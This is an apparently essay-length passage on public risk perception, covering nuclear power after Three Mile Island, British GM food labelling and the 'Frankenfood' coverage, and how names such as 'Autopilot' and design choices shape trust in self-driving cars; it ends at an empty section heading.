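*Rating the Risks*, an early report on the ratings of 30 hazards, shows that students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while members of a business club ranked it eighth. Experts ranked it 20th, according to *Perception of risk*. On average, people rated its risks at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality, seeing them as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but participants considered them more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded, so radiation alone cannot explain the ratings.

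The researchers also asked people to estimate deaths in an average year, and how many times higher the figure would be in a disastrous one. The product is each person's forecast for a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical analysis from the same period, put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. Assuming 100 working reactors, it estimated the odds against such an accident in the following year at about 2,000,000 to 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the public, because "prompt" deaths exclude people who die of cancer years later. Still, the researchers concluded that the potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its estimated yearly deaths.

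### Three Mile Island

On 16 March 1979, the thriller *The China Syndrome* opened in American cinemas. In it, a power company hides the dangers at its nuclear plant, and a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Twelve days after the film opened, a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes how the accident happened. Pumps that helped remove heat from the reactor failed, and the reactor shut itself down. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, but it then stuck open while the instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. The operators didn't know this and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. About half of it melted, which engineers discovered only during the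 clean-up.

Very little radiation reached the public. The roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem. A chest X-ray delivers about 6 millirem, and natural sources in the area deliver 100 to 125 a year. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was below 100 millirem. Federal experts estimated in May 1979 that the accident would cause about one additional cancer death among the people within 50 miles.

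Later health studies mostly agreed. In one study described by Walker, University of Pittsburgh researchers followed 32,135 people living within five miles of the plant and found no consistent evidence that the radiation had affected mortality. The main dissent came from Wing and colleagues, who concluded in 1997 that the accident had increased leukaemia and lung cancer. They used the same data as an earlier team, which had found no convincing evidence of harm and strongly rejected the new analysis.

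Three Mile Island became the standard example of signal value, or an accident's force as a warning, because it did so little physical harm. The NRC says that public fear and distrust increased after the accident. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988), a small study, offers more direct evidence that a single event can raise dread. It compared surveys from just before and just after the far worse explosion at the Chernobyl plant in the Soviet Union in 1986. After the explosion, people dreaded nuclear power more and saw its risk as better known but less severe.

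Officials at Three Mile Island worried that a safety measure could itself frighten people. The federal health secretary wanted to hand out potassium iodide, which stops the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine. Pennsylvania refused, mainly because the estimated dose was at most about 80 millirem and the guidelines set the threshold at 10,000. The governor also feared that the psychological effect of handing out the drug "could be devastating", but nobody tested whether he was right.

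People near the plant distrusted the power company more than the government. In a survey of 375 people living within 15 miles, taken in the first half of April, 69% approved of the government's handling of the emergency. In a larger survey that summer, 60% called the power company's public statements "totally useless".

After the accident, the NRC demanded better operator training, improved instruments and emergency plans for the surrounding area, and placed more inspectors at plants. The changes addressed real failings as well as public alarm. An investigation that the NRC itself commissioned found that the agency had virtually ignored operator training and was "incapable" of protecting public safety. On that evidence, people were right to take the accident as a warning, even though it had hurt few people or none.

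The accident also provided some reassurance. The steel vessel around the core held, and of an estimated 64 million curies of radioactive iodine, less than 20 curies escaped to the atmosphere. That was far less than experts had predicted for a severe accident, although later experiments suggested that another accident might release more.

Reactor orders in the United States had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, according to Walker's figures, although many people blame the accident for the end of reactor building in the country.

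| Period | Reactors ordered by American utilities |
|---|---|
| 1955–1965 | 22 |
| 1966–1968 | 68 |
| 1971 | 23 |
| 1972 | 39 |
| 1973 | 44 |
| 1975–1978 | 11 |

The 1973 oil embargo drained utilities' finances by raising the price of fuel for their non-nuclear plants, and it made borrowing more expensive by worsening inflation. A weak economy also slowed growth in electricity demand, which experts had expected to continue at 7% or more a year. Utilities cancelled or delayed coal plants too, but nuclear plants were affected more because they cost more to build. By late 1975, utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned nuclear projects and cancelled nine.

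After the accident, utilities no longer considered ordering new plants, and by early 1985 they had cancelled 28 plants, some of them nearly finished. Walker attributes the cancellations to weak demand, high interest rates, cost overruns, delays, protests and, in some cases, very poor construction. The NRC's new rules added to the costs, so the effects of fear and expense are hard to separate after 1979. The industry would probably have shrunk in the 1980s even without the accident, though perhaps by less.

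### Hiding the name

Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of nuclear power's name from the effect of its risk figures in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*. They asked 1,226 Americans to design an electricity supply that would cut carbon dioxide emissions. According to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*, the supply had to meet all of the country's demand in 2050 and halve the power sector's emissions. Participants could use wind, solar, nuclear, natural gas, ordinary coal, and coal with carbon capture.

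Participants used sliders to set the share of each energy source. Johnson (2019) reports in *Are You Biased Against Nuclear Power?* that the program then told them how many people might die from pollution or accidents. Half saw the names of the technologies, while the other half saw only "Technology 1", "Technology 2" and so on. According to Dove and Clark's university press release, *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, both groups had the same statistics, including the number of deaths in the worst past accident with each technology.

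People who saw the names chose a nuclear share of the electricity mix that was 6.6 percentage points smaller than the share chosen by people who did not. Abdulla and colleagues conclude that dread leads people to choose 40% less nuclear generation in 2050 than they otherwise would. For 6.6 points to be a 40% reduction, the share chosen without the names would have to be 16.5%. Pacific Standard's account of the study puts that share at more than 25%, which would make the reduction about a quarter. The 6.6-point difference is therefore the safer figure to quote.

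Because the numbers were the same for both groups, the difference must come from the names. Dread of nuclear power is a likely cause, but the word "nuclear" may also bring to mind radioactive waste, weapons, abandoned towns or budgets that doubled, none of which appear in a count of deaths. Hiding the names also removed the effect of people's liking for the other technologies. Since the shares must add up to 100%, a participant who loves solar power would give nuclear power a smaller share when the names were visible, even without dreading it. Researchers could separate these effects by hiding only the word "nuclear" or by asking participants why they chose as they did.

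Even when people could see the name, they still chose some nuclear power, though less of it. Vaishnav told Johnson that researchers who model energy plans should therefore consider smaller amounts of nuclear power instead of leaving it out because people dislike it. For example, if the cheapest plan for cutting emissions included 100 new nuclear plants, a planner could allow for dread by building 60.

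The experiment doesn't show that a friendlier name would work. "Technology 3" has no associations, good or bad, but a company that wants to build a reactor has to tell people what it is building. A new name might lose its advantage as soon as people learned what it referred to.

### Whether dread is reasonable

Abdulla and colleagues contrast dread with "actuarial" risk, which they measure in deaths. Dread that exceeds the actuarial risk is not necessarily a mistake, because past deaths are a poor guide to the risk of a technology whose worst accidents are very rare. Most years will pass without such an accident whether the yearly odds are one in a thousand or one in a million, and the worst accident so far may not be the worst possible.

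People may also have good reason to doubt the experts' odds. Suppose the Reactor Safety Study's figure of 1 in 2,000,000 is probably right, but there is a 1% chance that it overlooked something and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, roughly 20 times the official figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Three Mile Island showed that such oversights happen, since neither the operators nor the regulator had prepared for what went wrong.

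Defenders of nuclear power can accept this and still argue that the expected harm is small. At 1 in 100,000 a year, an accident that kills 3,300 people causes an average of about 0.03 deaths a year. Coal plants pollute the air every day, even without an accident, so a country that replaces reactors with coal plants out of dread may well have more deaths. The physicist Hans Bethe argued in the 1970s that even if a core melted, a large release of radiation was extremely unlikely. At Three Mile Island, the containment did keep most of the dangerous material inside.

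However, average deaths leave out much of the harm a catastrophe does. The Chernobyl accident killed 31 workers within a short time, and about 130,000 people had to leave their homes permanently. Almost none of them had a say in the risk. Someone can reasonably consider one such event worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years and places. Accident statistics can't refute that judgment, because it is about values.

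Dread seems a reasonable response to how bad a nuclear accident could be and how uncertain the odds are. It is much less reasonable when it rests on the belief that a power plant can explode like a bomb. The 1978 rankings are also hard to defend as judgments of the present risk of death, which is what people were asked about. They ranked nuclear power above smoking and motor vehicles, which were certainly killing far more people.

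### Support in 2025 and 2026

American support for nuclear power is near its highest level in recent decades. In March 2025, 61% of Americans favoured using it for electricity and 35% were opposed, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Support was up six points from 2023 and one point below the 2010 record. As recently as 2016, a majority had been opposed. In March 2026, 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, a record for that question, and 25% wanted less (Gallup, 2026). Solar power (66%) and wind (55%) were still more popular.

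Support for nuclear power depends on the question asked. *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (American Nuclear Society, 2025) notes that four surveys all found strong support but sometimes differed widely in the details. Gallup (2026) found that 45% of Americans favoured a nuclear plant in their own area and 53% opposed one. Men favoured a local plant by 60% to 38%, while women opposed one by 67% to 31%.

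The reason support has risen is less clear. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm that also advises on how to win support for nuclear power, says support has historically been highest when people worry about energy. But Gallup found no significant increase in energy concerns after the Iran war began. Better knowledge doesn't seem to be the reason either, since Bisconti found that people felt less well informed about nuclear power in 2026 than in 2025, yet viewed it more favourably. None of these polls measured dread, so they can't show whether people fear nuclear power less or fear it as much as before but want the electricity more.

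Singapore is studying whether to use nuclear power. In *Whitepaper on understanding public perspectives of nuclear power*, Jensen (2026) draws on international research to argue that any programme there will depend heavily on public acceptance. When people picture the risk, they still think mainly of Chernobyl and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Many don't clearly distinguish old reactor designs from new ones, so a safer design may do little to reassure them.

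Public support also doesn't guarantee new plants. When the hidden-name experiment came out, Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) commented that huge costs were a bigger obstacle to new American reactors than public fear. Local opposition isn't a good measure of dread either. An AI data centre carries no risk of a meltdown, yet seven in ten Americans oppose having one in their area, more than oppose a nuclear plant.

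## Genetically modified food and the effect of choice

Shoppers who are worried about a food can usually choose not to buy it, whereas people who live near a nuclear power plant are exposed to its risk whether or not they want its electricity. Two genetically modified (GM) foods, made from organisms whose genes scientists had altered, reached British shops in 1996. One was a clearly labelled tomato purée, and the other was soya that manufacturers put into processed food without a label. The purée sold well for more than two years, while the soya caused a long public argument. Don Grierson, the biologist whose research led to the purée, thought shoppers had accepted it because the label gave them a choice.

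### The labelled purée

Grierson's group at the University of Nottingham found a gene that softens ripe tomatoes, and a way to inactivate it. The drug company Zeneca used this to make a purée that was cheaper because less fruit rotted before processing. According to the Sainsbury Archive's *Genetically Modified Tomato Puree* press release (1996), the tins were on sale at 100 Sainsbury's supermarkets by 4 February. The Safeway chain sold them too. The label stated that the fruit was genetically modified and that this reduced waste and saved energy, according to Chemistry World's *Zeneca brought puree from genetically modified tomatoes onto UK supermarket shelves*. Ordinary purée was available alongside it. The Independent reported before the launch that both chains were preparing leaflets, partly to counter the image of "Frankenstein's tomato".

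A 170-gram tin of the genetically modified tomato purée cost 29p, the same as 142 grams of the ordinary kind, as Goddard reported in *A puree genius at his work* (1998), so shoppers got about 20% more for their money. By July 1998 they had bought 1.6 million tins, or roughly 55,000 a month. Demand had grown since the launch, and Zeneca couldn't get enough tomatoes to meet it. The purée had taken half the market at the two chains, according to The Independent's *Experts approve genetically altered tomatoes*.

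In *Big brother doesn't understand you*, Quaife doubts that these sales showed acceptance of GM food. One person involved in the launch told him that his company had chosen shops where tinned purée sold well, mainly in student towns, because students look for low prices and will try new things. Another said that a few supporters of the technology had pushed for a price cut of 2p a tin to give customers a reason to buy it. Quaife also cites a Lancaster University study from the time of the launch. One participant said she was too rushed when shopping to think about such things, and most of the discussion groups felt resigned to a technology they couldn't stop.

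Quaife's suggestion that the purée may have had virtually no real support among consumers seems too strong, since it was conspicuously labelled and had half the market. But buying a cheap tin shows only that someone will eat this product at this price, not that they approve of GM food in general. One retailer told Quaife that customers weren't concerned about genetic engineering until somebody asked them about it. If so, their acceptance may not have been very firm.

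### Soya in processed food

In the autumn of 1996, Europe began to receive shipments of North American soya and maize that mixed GM and ordinary crops. The American company Monsanto had given its soya a gene from a soil bacterium so that the plants would survive the weedkiller glyphosate. This helped farmers but gave shoppers no obvious benefit. Manufacturers used soya in so many foods that people could hardly tell when they were eating the GM kind. In March 1999, Safeway still had GM ingredients in 150 of its 9,000 own-brand products, including chicken Kiev and potato wedges, according to The Independent's *Tesco isolated over policy on GM foods*.

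| | Tomato purée | Soya |
|---|---|---|
| Label | On the tin from the start, voluntarily | None at first; European rules took effect in September 1998 |
| Ordinary version | On the same shelves | Hard to identify |
| Benefit to shoppers | More purée for the same price | None obvious |
| Evidence of how people reacted | Sales | Polls, protests, press coverage and retailers' decisions |

The last row is a serious problem for the comparison. Shoppers couldn't easily refuse the soya, so no sales figures show how many would have refused it. We are comparing what people bought in one case with what they, newspapers or campaigners said in the other.

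### Pusztai and "Frankenfood"

In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a food scientist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said in a television documentary that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. He also said the public were being used as guinea pigs, a remark he later called "not a wise comment, but a fair one", according to The Guardian (1999). The potatoes were experimental, and he had not yet published the work. The institute suspended him. *The case of the FLAVR SAVR tomato* (2000) notes that an independent analysis Pusztai commissioned did not support the conclusions he gave in the broadcast.

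Sales of the purée fell sharply that autumn. Shoppers bought a little over 1.8 million tins from 1996 to early 1999, so they bought only about 200,000 after July 1998. In the terms of the rating studies, the broadcast had high signal value because people took it as a warning about GM food in general, even though it reported no harm to anyone.

The argument peaked the following February, when The Guardian published a letter from a group of scientists supporting Pusztai. In *The ‘Great GM Food Debate’*, Durant and Lindsey (2000) analysed the press and broadcast coverage for Parliament. GM food was the lead story in the national media for eight to ten days. Several newspapers campaigned against it and used names such as "Frankenfood". When Prime Minister Tony Blair said he ate GM food and considered it safe, the Daily Mirror called him "The Prime Monster". The Daily Telegraph's headline that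 day was "Blair gives his blessing to GM foods".

These headlines are a clear case of framing, but nobody measured how each one affected its readers. Durant and Lindsey found that claims about the harm from "Frankenfoods" appeared only in the campaigning papers, which also published more commentary and called for moratoriums or labels. Any effect of the word therefore can't be separated from the effect of the rest of their coverage. The image of "Frankenstein's tomato" was in circulation before the launch, yet the purée still sold well in 1996.

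Monsanto's public relations campaign to win over Europeans backfired, according to Democracy Now!'s *Monsanto’s Seeds of Discord* (1999). The frozen-food chain Iceland had already removed GM ingredients from its own brands in 1998. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's announced in March 1999 that they would do the same, according to FWi's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999). By July, Sainsbury's said it had finished, according to Houchin's *Sainsbury brand goes GM-free* (1999). The shops also didn't reorder the GM purée when their stock ran out, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*, so shoppers who wanted it could no longer choose it.

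### Testing the explanation

Choice alone can't explain why the purée failed. In the autumn of 1998 it was still labelled as genetically modified, and shoppers could still buy the ordinary kind, yet sales collapsed. A weaker version of the explanation is that unlabelled soya made people angry and led them to distrust all genetically modified food. Durant and Lindsey give the soya this kind of role, saying that its arrival united consumer groups, environmentalists and organic farmers against GM food. The Daily Mirror campaigned for labels, which suggests that its editors thought readers cared about choice. But demand for the purée was still growing almost two years after the soya arrived, so any distrust must have taken a long time to affect the purée's sales.

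Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), is the main rival explanation. In March 1996, after years of official reassurance about beef, the British health minister told Parliament that infected beef was the most likely source of a new fatal brain disease in people. Durant and Lindsey found that 25% of newspaper articles on GM food in January 1999 also mentioned BSE or a related term, though only 13% did over January–June as a whole. In a poll early that year, most people said they didn't trust ministers to make the right decisions on food safety. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because the BSE announcement came only a month after the purée's launch and sales grew afterwards.

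Publicity fits the timing best, since demand was strong in July, the broadcast came in August and sales fell in the autumn. It may have had this effect only because BSE and the soya had already made the public suspicious. Durant and Lindsey argue that the scientists' letter "did not cause" the February storm and that some other event might have set it off. They also doubt that editors would have campaigned without expecting their readers to agree, so press coverage and public concern probably strengthened each other.

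The soya also differed from the purée in who benefited. In a speech published by The Independent as *Genetically modified food is safe and tasty*, a former head of the government's advisory committee on novel foods said that the purée offered shoppers "both advantage and choice" and the soya offered neither. Safeway likewise explained its withdrawal by saying that GM soya and maize offered its customers no tangible benefits. In the experiments with one-sided texts, telling people that a technology had little benefit did not make them rate it as riskier. The soya's lack of benefit may therefore have given people no reason to accept a risk, without making the risk seem larger.

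To separate the effect of choice from that of benefit, we would need two more products, a labelled one that offered shoppers nothing and an unlabelled one that saved them money. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural biotechnology and public attitudes in the European Union*, found that Europeans continued to support medical uses of biotechnology while turning against GM food. That finding doesn't separate the two effects, because patients usually both choose their medicines and benefit from them.

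The table below compares countries using the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys. The first two rows show the percentage of people with an opinion who agreed that GM food should be encouraged. The second row is a simple average of the 14 other countries that belonged to the European Union in 1996. The last row shows the percentage of people who were optimistic about biotechnology minus the percentage who were pessimistic, also among those with an opinion.

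| | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for GM food, United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Support for GM food, 14 other countries | 49.4 | 39.6 | 41.8 | 31.5 | 26.5 |
| Optimism about biotechnology, United Kingdom | 26 | 5 | 17 | 50 | 50 |

British support for GM food fell by 15 points between 1996 and 1999, compared with an average of about 10 elsewhere and 28 in Greece. Most of the British decline could therefore have had causes common to Europe, such as the soya imports or BSE, although other countries had their own campaigns and scares. British optimism about biotechnology fell from 53 in 1991 to 26 in 1996, so the decline began before either GM product went on sale. By 2010, Britain had the highest support of the 15 countries, which makes it hard to argue that the "Frankenfood" headlines did lasting damage there.

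The 2010 survey asked whether people thought GM food was safe, beneficial, fair and natural. Perceived safety predicted support best, but these questions did not cover choice. Starr claimed that people *accept* larger risks when they choose them, so a shopper could consider the purée and the soya equally risky but object only to the one they couldn't avoid. People who choose to buy a tin of GM purée, or to install an AI agent such as OpenClaw, are also probably less worried about it to begin with.

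### "Mad cow" in French newspapers

Mad cow disease provides some evidence about the effect of a name. *Risk Perception of the “Mad Cow Disease” in France* (Setbon, Raude and colleagues, 2005) describes a long period after 1996 in which French people feared beef and the market collapsed. Newspapers used both the emotional name "mad cow" and scientific names for the disease. *Emotional and Deliberative Reactions to a Public Crisis* (Sinaceur, Heath and Cole, 2005) compares the use of each kind of name with how much beef people ate in the following months.

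People ate less beef after months in which many articles used the term "mad cow", but not after articles that used the disease's scientific names. A government bureaucracy's actions on the disease instead followed articles that used the scientific names rather than "mad cow".

These field data can't show that the name caused people to eat less beef. Journalists may have written "mad cow" more often when the news was frightening, and scientific names when there was new research for officials to act on. So the researchers also varied the name in a laboratory study. People who saw "mad cow" based their choices solely on their emotional reactions, while those who saw a scientific name also considered how likely they thought harm was. Sinaceur and colleagues conclude that "mad cow" produces less rational behaviour, and note that the term is two to four times more common than the scientific names.

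The two parts support each other well, because the field data cover what people actually ate and the laboratory study is much less open to the objection about frightening news. However, fear may not be the only difference between the names. Part of the effect could come from whether readers understood the news at all, since someone who reads "bovine spongiform encephalopathy" may not realise that the article is about beef, while "mad cow" includes the name of the sick animal.

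### Labels in Vermont

Opponents of compulsory GM labels often argue that shoppers will read them as warnings. Supporters reply that labels make the food seem less risky by giving people a sense of control or more trust in it. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, tested this in Vermont, the only American state where such a law had taken effect. From 1 July 2016, Vermont required food packages to carry a short statement such as "produced using genetic engineering". A federal law overrode the requirement within weeks, but many labels stayed on packages for months.

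The researchers combined 7,871 survey responses from before and after that date. Vermonters rated their support for or opposition to GM food by telephone, while people in other states rated online how concerned they were that it was a health hazard. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most negative.

| Survey | Vermont, average opposition | Other states, average concern |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
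| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016, after labels | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017, after labels | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Because the questions differed, Kolodinsky and Lusk compared the changes instead of the levels. Average opposition in Vermont fell by 0.24 points after the labels appeared, while concern elsewhere rose by 0.04. The difference between these changes, 0.28 points, is their simplest estimate of the labels' effect.

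Their headline result, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a model that also gives each place its own trend. Opposition in Vermont was rising before the labels, and the model assumes it would have kept rising, which increases the estimated effect to 0.59 points. They then divide this by 3.08, the predicted level of opposition after labelling. Dividing by 3.67, the level the model implies without labels, would give 16%. The simple estimate gives about 7%.

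The result also depends heavily on the high reading in March 2016. Opposition in Vermont and concern elsewhere hardly changed between March 2014 and March 2017. The survey gives no sign that the labels frightened people, but it is weaker evidence that they reassured anyone for long.

Even if the labels did reduce opposition, the reason is unclear. In a Purdue University press release by Wallheimer, Lusk suggests that shoppers may have seen the label on a brand they already trusted and decided the ingredients must be all right. Vermonters were also asked about their opposition to GM food, not about its risk, so they could have thought it just as risky as before but opposed it less because they could now avoid it.

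## Self-driving cars: names, friendly design and experience

A self-driving car resembles an AI agent more closely than a reactor or a tin of purée does, because it acts for its user and can make mistakes while the user isn't watching. It also endangers people who never chose to use it, such as pedestrians.

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but its driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over. Driverless taxis are Level 4: they need no driver but work only in certain places or conditions. A driver who feels too safe in a Level 2 car may stop watching the road, whereas feeling safe does no harm in a driverless taxi because the passenger has nothing to do.

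### What "Autopilot" suggests to drivers

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name*, tested whether the name of a Level 2 system affects what drivers think they can safely do while using it. A nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers in 2018 covered five names then on the market: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used. Each driver answered questions about two names chosen at random, so about 800 people judged each one. The interviewers didn't mention the car brands or describe the systems.

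The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, ran the study. According to its *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. People asked about Autopilot were also more likely to think they could safely read a book, text or look at the scenery. Six percent thought a nap would be fine, compared with 3% for the other systems. The other four names differed much less from one another.

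Drivers were partly wrong about which systems let them take their hands off the wheel. Four of the five systems, including Autopilot, warned drivers who did this. Super Cruise instead used a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead, yet fewer people thought they could let go of the wheel with it than with Autopilot.

With samples this large, a gap of at least 15 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the word alone may not have caused it. Many participants had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, and perhaps of claims about it by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, while few would have known Driving Assistant Plus. The experiment that hid the word "nuclear" had a similar problem, because people's reactions to a familiar name also reflect what they already know about the thing it names. Researchers could separate the effect of the word from the effect of its reputation by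 giving drivers invented names. For a driver about to use the car, though, it matters little which of the two causes the false impression.

Dashboard displays can also confuse people. In a second IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes and tried to work out from the dashboard what its Level 2 system was doing. Most of those without training couldn't tell when the car had stopped keeping itself in its lane. Many of those given a short briefing could tell, but they often couldn't explain why it had done so.

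### Rulings on the name

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla over its advertising. The complaint covered the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a claim about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). In December 2025, the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the use of "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The ruling described Tesla's naming as "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

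The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV instead gave the company 60 days to act, and by February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". Tesla has since sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

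Tesla objected that "not one single customer came forward" with a problem (Insurance Journal, *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold*, 2025). This is a weak defence, because a driver who overestimates the system may not find out unless something goes wrong. A better defence is that airline pilots also supervise their autopilots, so the name "Autopilot" is accurate for people who know how planes work. But nearly half of the drivers in the IIHS survey apparently understood it differently.

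Tesla began calling its system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026 to help win approval there, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). The company kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American website. Any difference in how attentive drivers are under the two names could come from the software rather than the name, because the version that Dutch regulators approved in April is more restrictive than the American one.

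Courts have dealt with the names mostly in cases about crashes. In 2019 a driver in Florida bent down to look for his dropped phone while his Tesla was on Autopilot. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing a 22-year-old woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, and a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury found Tesla 33% responsible (凤凰网科技, 2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court to cancel or reduce the award.

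The victims' lawyers argued that the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead, according to Fortune (2025). But the jury also found that the technology had failed, so the verdict doesn't show how much the name contributed.

The name "Autopilot" was more central to a lawsuit by the family of a California driver who died in 2023 when his Tesla hit a fire truck. The family argued that Tesla's advertising had made him believe the car would drive itself. Tesla replied that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. The judge called the name "plausibly misleading" and allowed the case to go to a jury, but Tesla settled in September 2026 (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026), so no jury decided what the driver had understood the name to mean.

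In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that thousands of Californian buyers couldn't sue Tesla together over its claim that their cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving, because they hadn't shown that every buyer had seen the claim (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

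### A car called Iris

A product's presentation can also make it seem human. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) randomly assigned 100 people (average age 26) to one of three groups in a driving simulator. The first group drove a normal car. The second had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and an experimenter explained its features and what was about to happen. The third had the same self-driving car, but the experimenter called it Iris and referred to it as female, and a recorded human voice gave the explanations.

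Everyone drove a course of about six minutes and then rated the car. Towards the end of a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers made this crash almost impossible to avoid, and it was clearly the other driver's fault. They measured how much each person's heart rate rose, and 42 students watched the videos and rated how startled each person looked. The researchers treated calmness during the crash as a sign of trust.

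The table compares Iris with the plain self-driving car. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, and 0.5 is usually considered a medium effect. The figures for liking and stated trust are approximate because they come from subtracting one car's reported advantage over the normal car from the other's.

| Measure | Difference made by the name, gender and voice | Statistically significant? |
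|---|---|---|
| Seeming to have a humanlike mind | +0.65 | Yes |
| Liking | about +0.1 | No |
| Trust, as people stated it | about +0.3 | No |
| Calmness in the crash | +0.68 | Yes |
| Blame for the crash | −0.44 | Yes |

On a score combining stated trust and calmness, people trusted Iris more, by 0.48 standard deviations. Many people remember the study for this result, but it depends heavily on how calm people were in the crash. Answers to the trust questions alone did not differ reliably. Those questions included how safe people would feel if they owned such a car, which is the closest the study came to measuring perceived risk. With only about 33 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The familiar recorded voice may also have soothed people in the crash without changing their opinion of the car.

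People liked Iris barely more than the plain car, which fits poorly with an explanation based on the affect heuristic. Waytz and colleagues instead propose that people expect a car to drive better if it seems able to think and sense its surroundings. In their statistical analysis, people who saw more of a mind in the car also trusted it more, which is consistent with this explanation. But as with the texts on nuclear power, such an analysis can't show which judgment came first.

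The result on blame could matter to any company that gives its product a name and a voice. People in the Iris group put less blame on the car, its designers and the company combined than people with the plain self-driving car did, but more than people who had driven the normal car. The researchers note that they could test only a crash that was someone else's fault. If Iris had caused it, people might have forgiven a car that seemed thoughtful, or they might have been angrier because they thought it should have known better.

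In the same year, Google unveiled a small, rounded two-seat prototype whose headlights and front sensor resembled eyes and a nose. The company wanted people to find it approachable. Epley's theory gives some reason to expect this to work. Chicago Booth explains that eyes or a voice can be enough to make people think of an object as human. But no published experiment seems to have measured whether the face changed how risky people thought the car was. A poll before and after the launch couldn't have isolated the face's effect, because people also learned that the car had no steering wheel or pedals, which could make a passenger feel less in control, and a top speed of 25 mph, which could be reassuring. A proper test would show people the same car with and without the face.

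### "Trustworthy" and "reliable"

Changing a single word in a description seems to affect people's judgments much less than giving a car a name and a voice. Dorsch and Deroy, in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025), gave 478 online participants guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". The participants then judged three short scenarios about AI that assists drivers and rated eight statements about the technology. Some philosophers argue that "trustworthy" is the wrong word for a machine, since trust involves expecting goodwill, and that "reliable" is more accurate.

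| Average rating, out of 5 | "Trustworthy" | "Reliable" |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is accountable | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| The AI deserves blame | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| Confidence in driving with it | 3.42 | 3.50 |
| Confidence in learning to use it | 3.52 | 3.59 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and neither was the difference in the overall acceptance score. The word "trustworthy" had a significant effect on only two of the eight statements. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more that it would be easy to learn to use and that it cares about people's well-being.

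Neither result is very strong. If a label had no effect, eight independent tests at the usual 5% significance level would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). The result on ease of use was only just significant. The result on well-being was clearly significant, but participants given the "trustworthy" text had read that such AI "should care about ethical norms", so they may have been repeating what they had read.

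Dorsch and Deroy conclude that developers would lose nothing by writing "reliable" instead of "trustworthy". That seems fair as a comparison of the two words, but both are positive, and every group read a text with at least one of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether calling a system trustworthy makes it seem safer than giving it no label. Its participants also only read about a car, while those in the simulator sat in one and listened to it.

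### What riding in one changes

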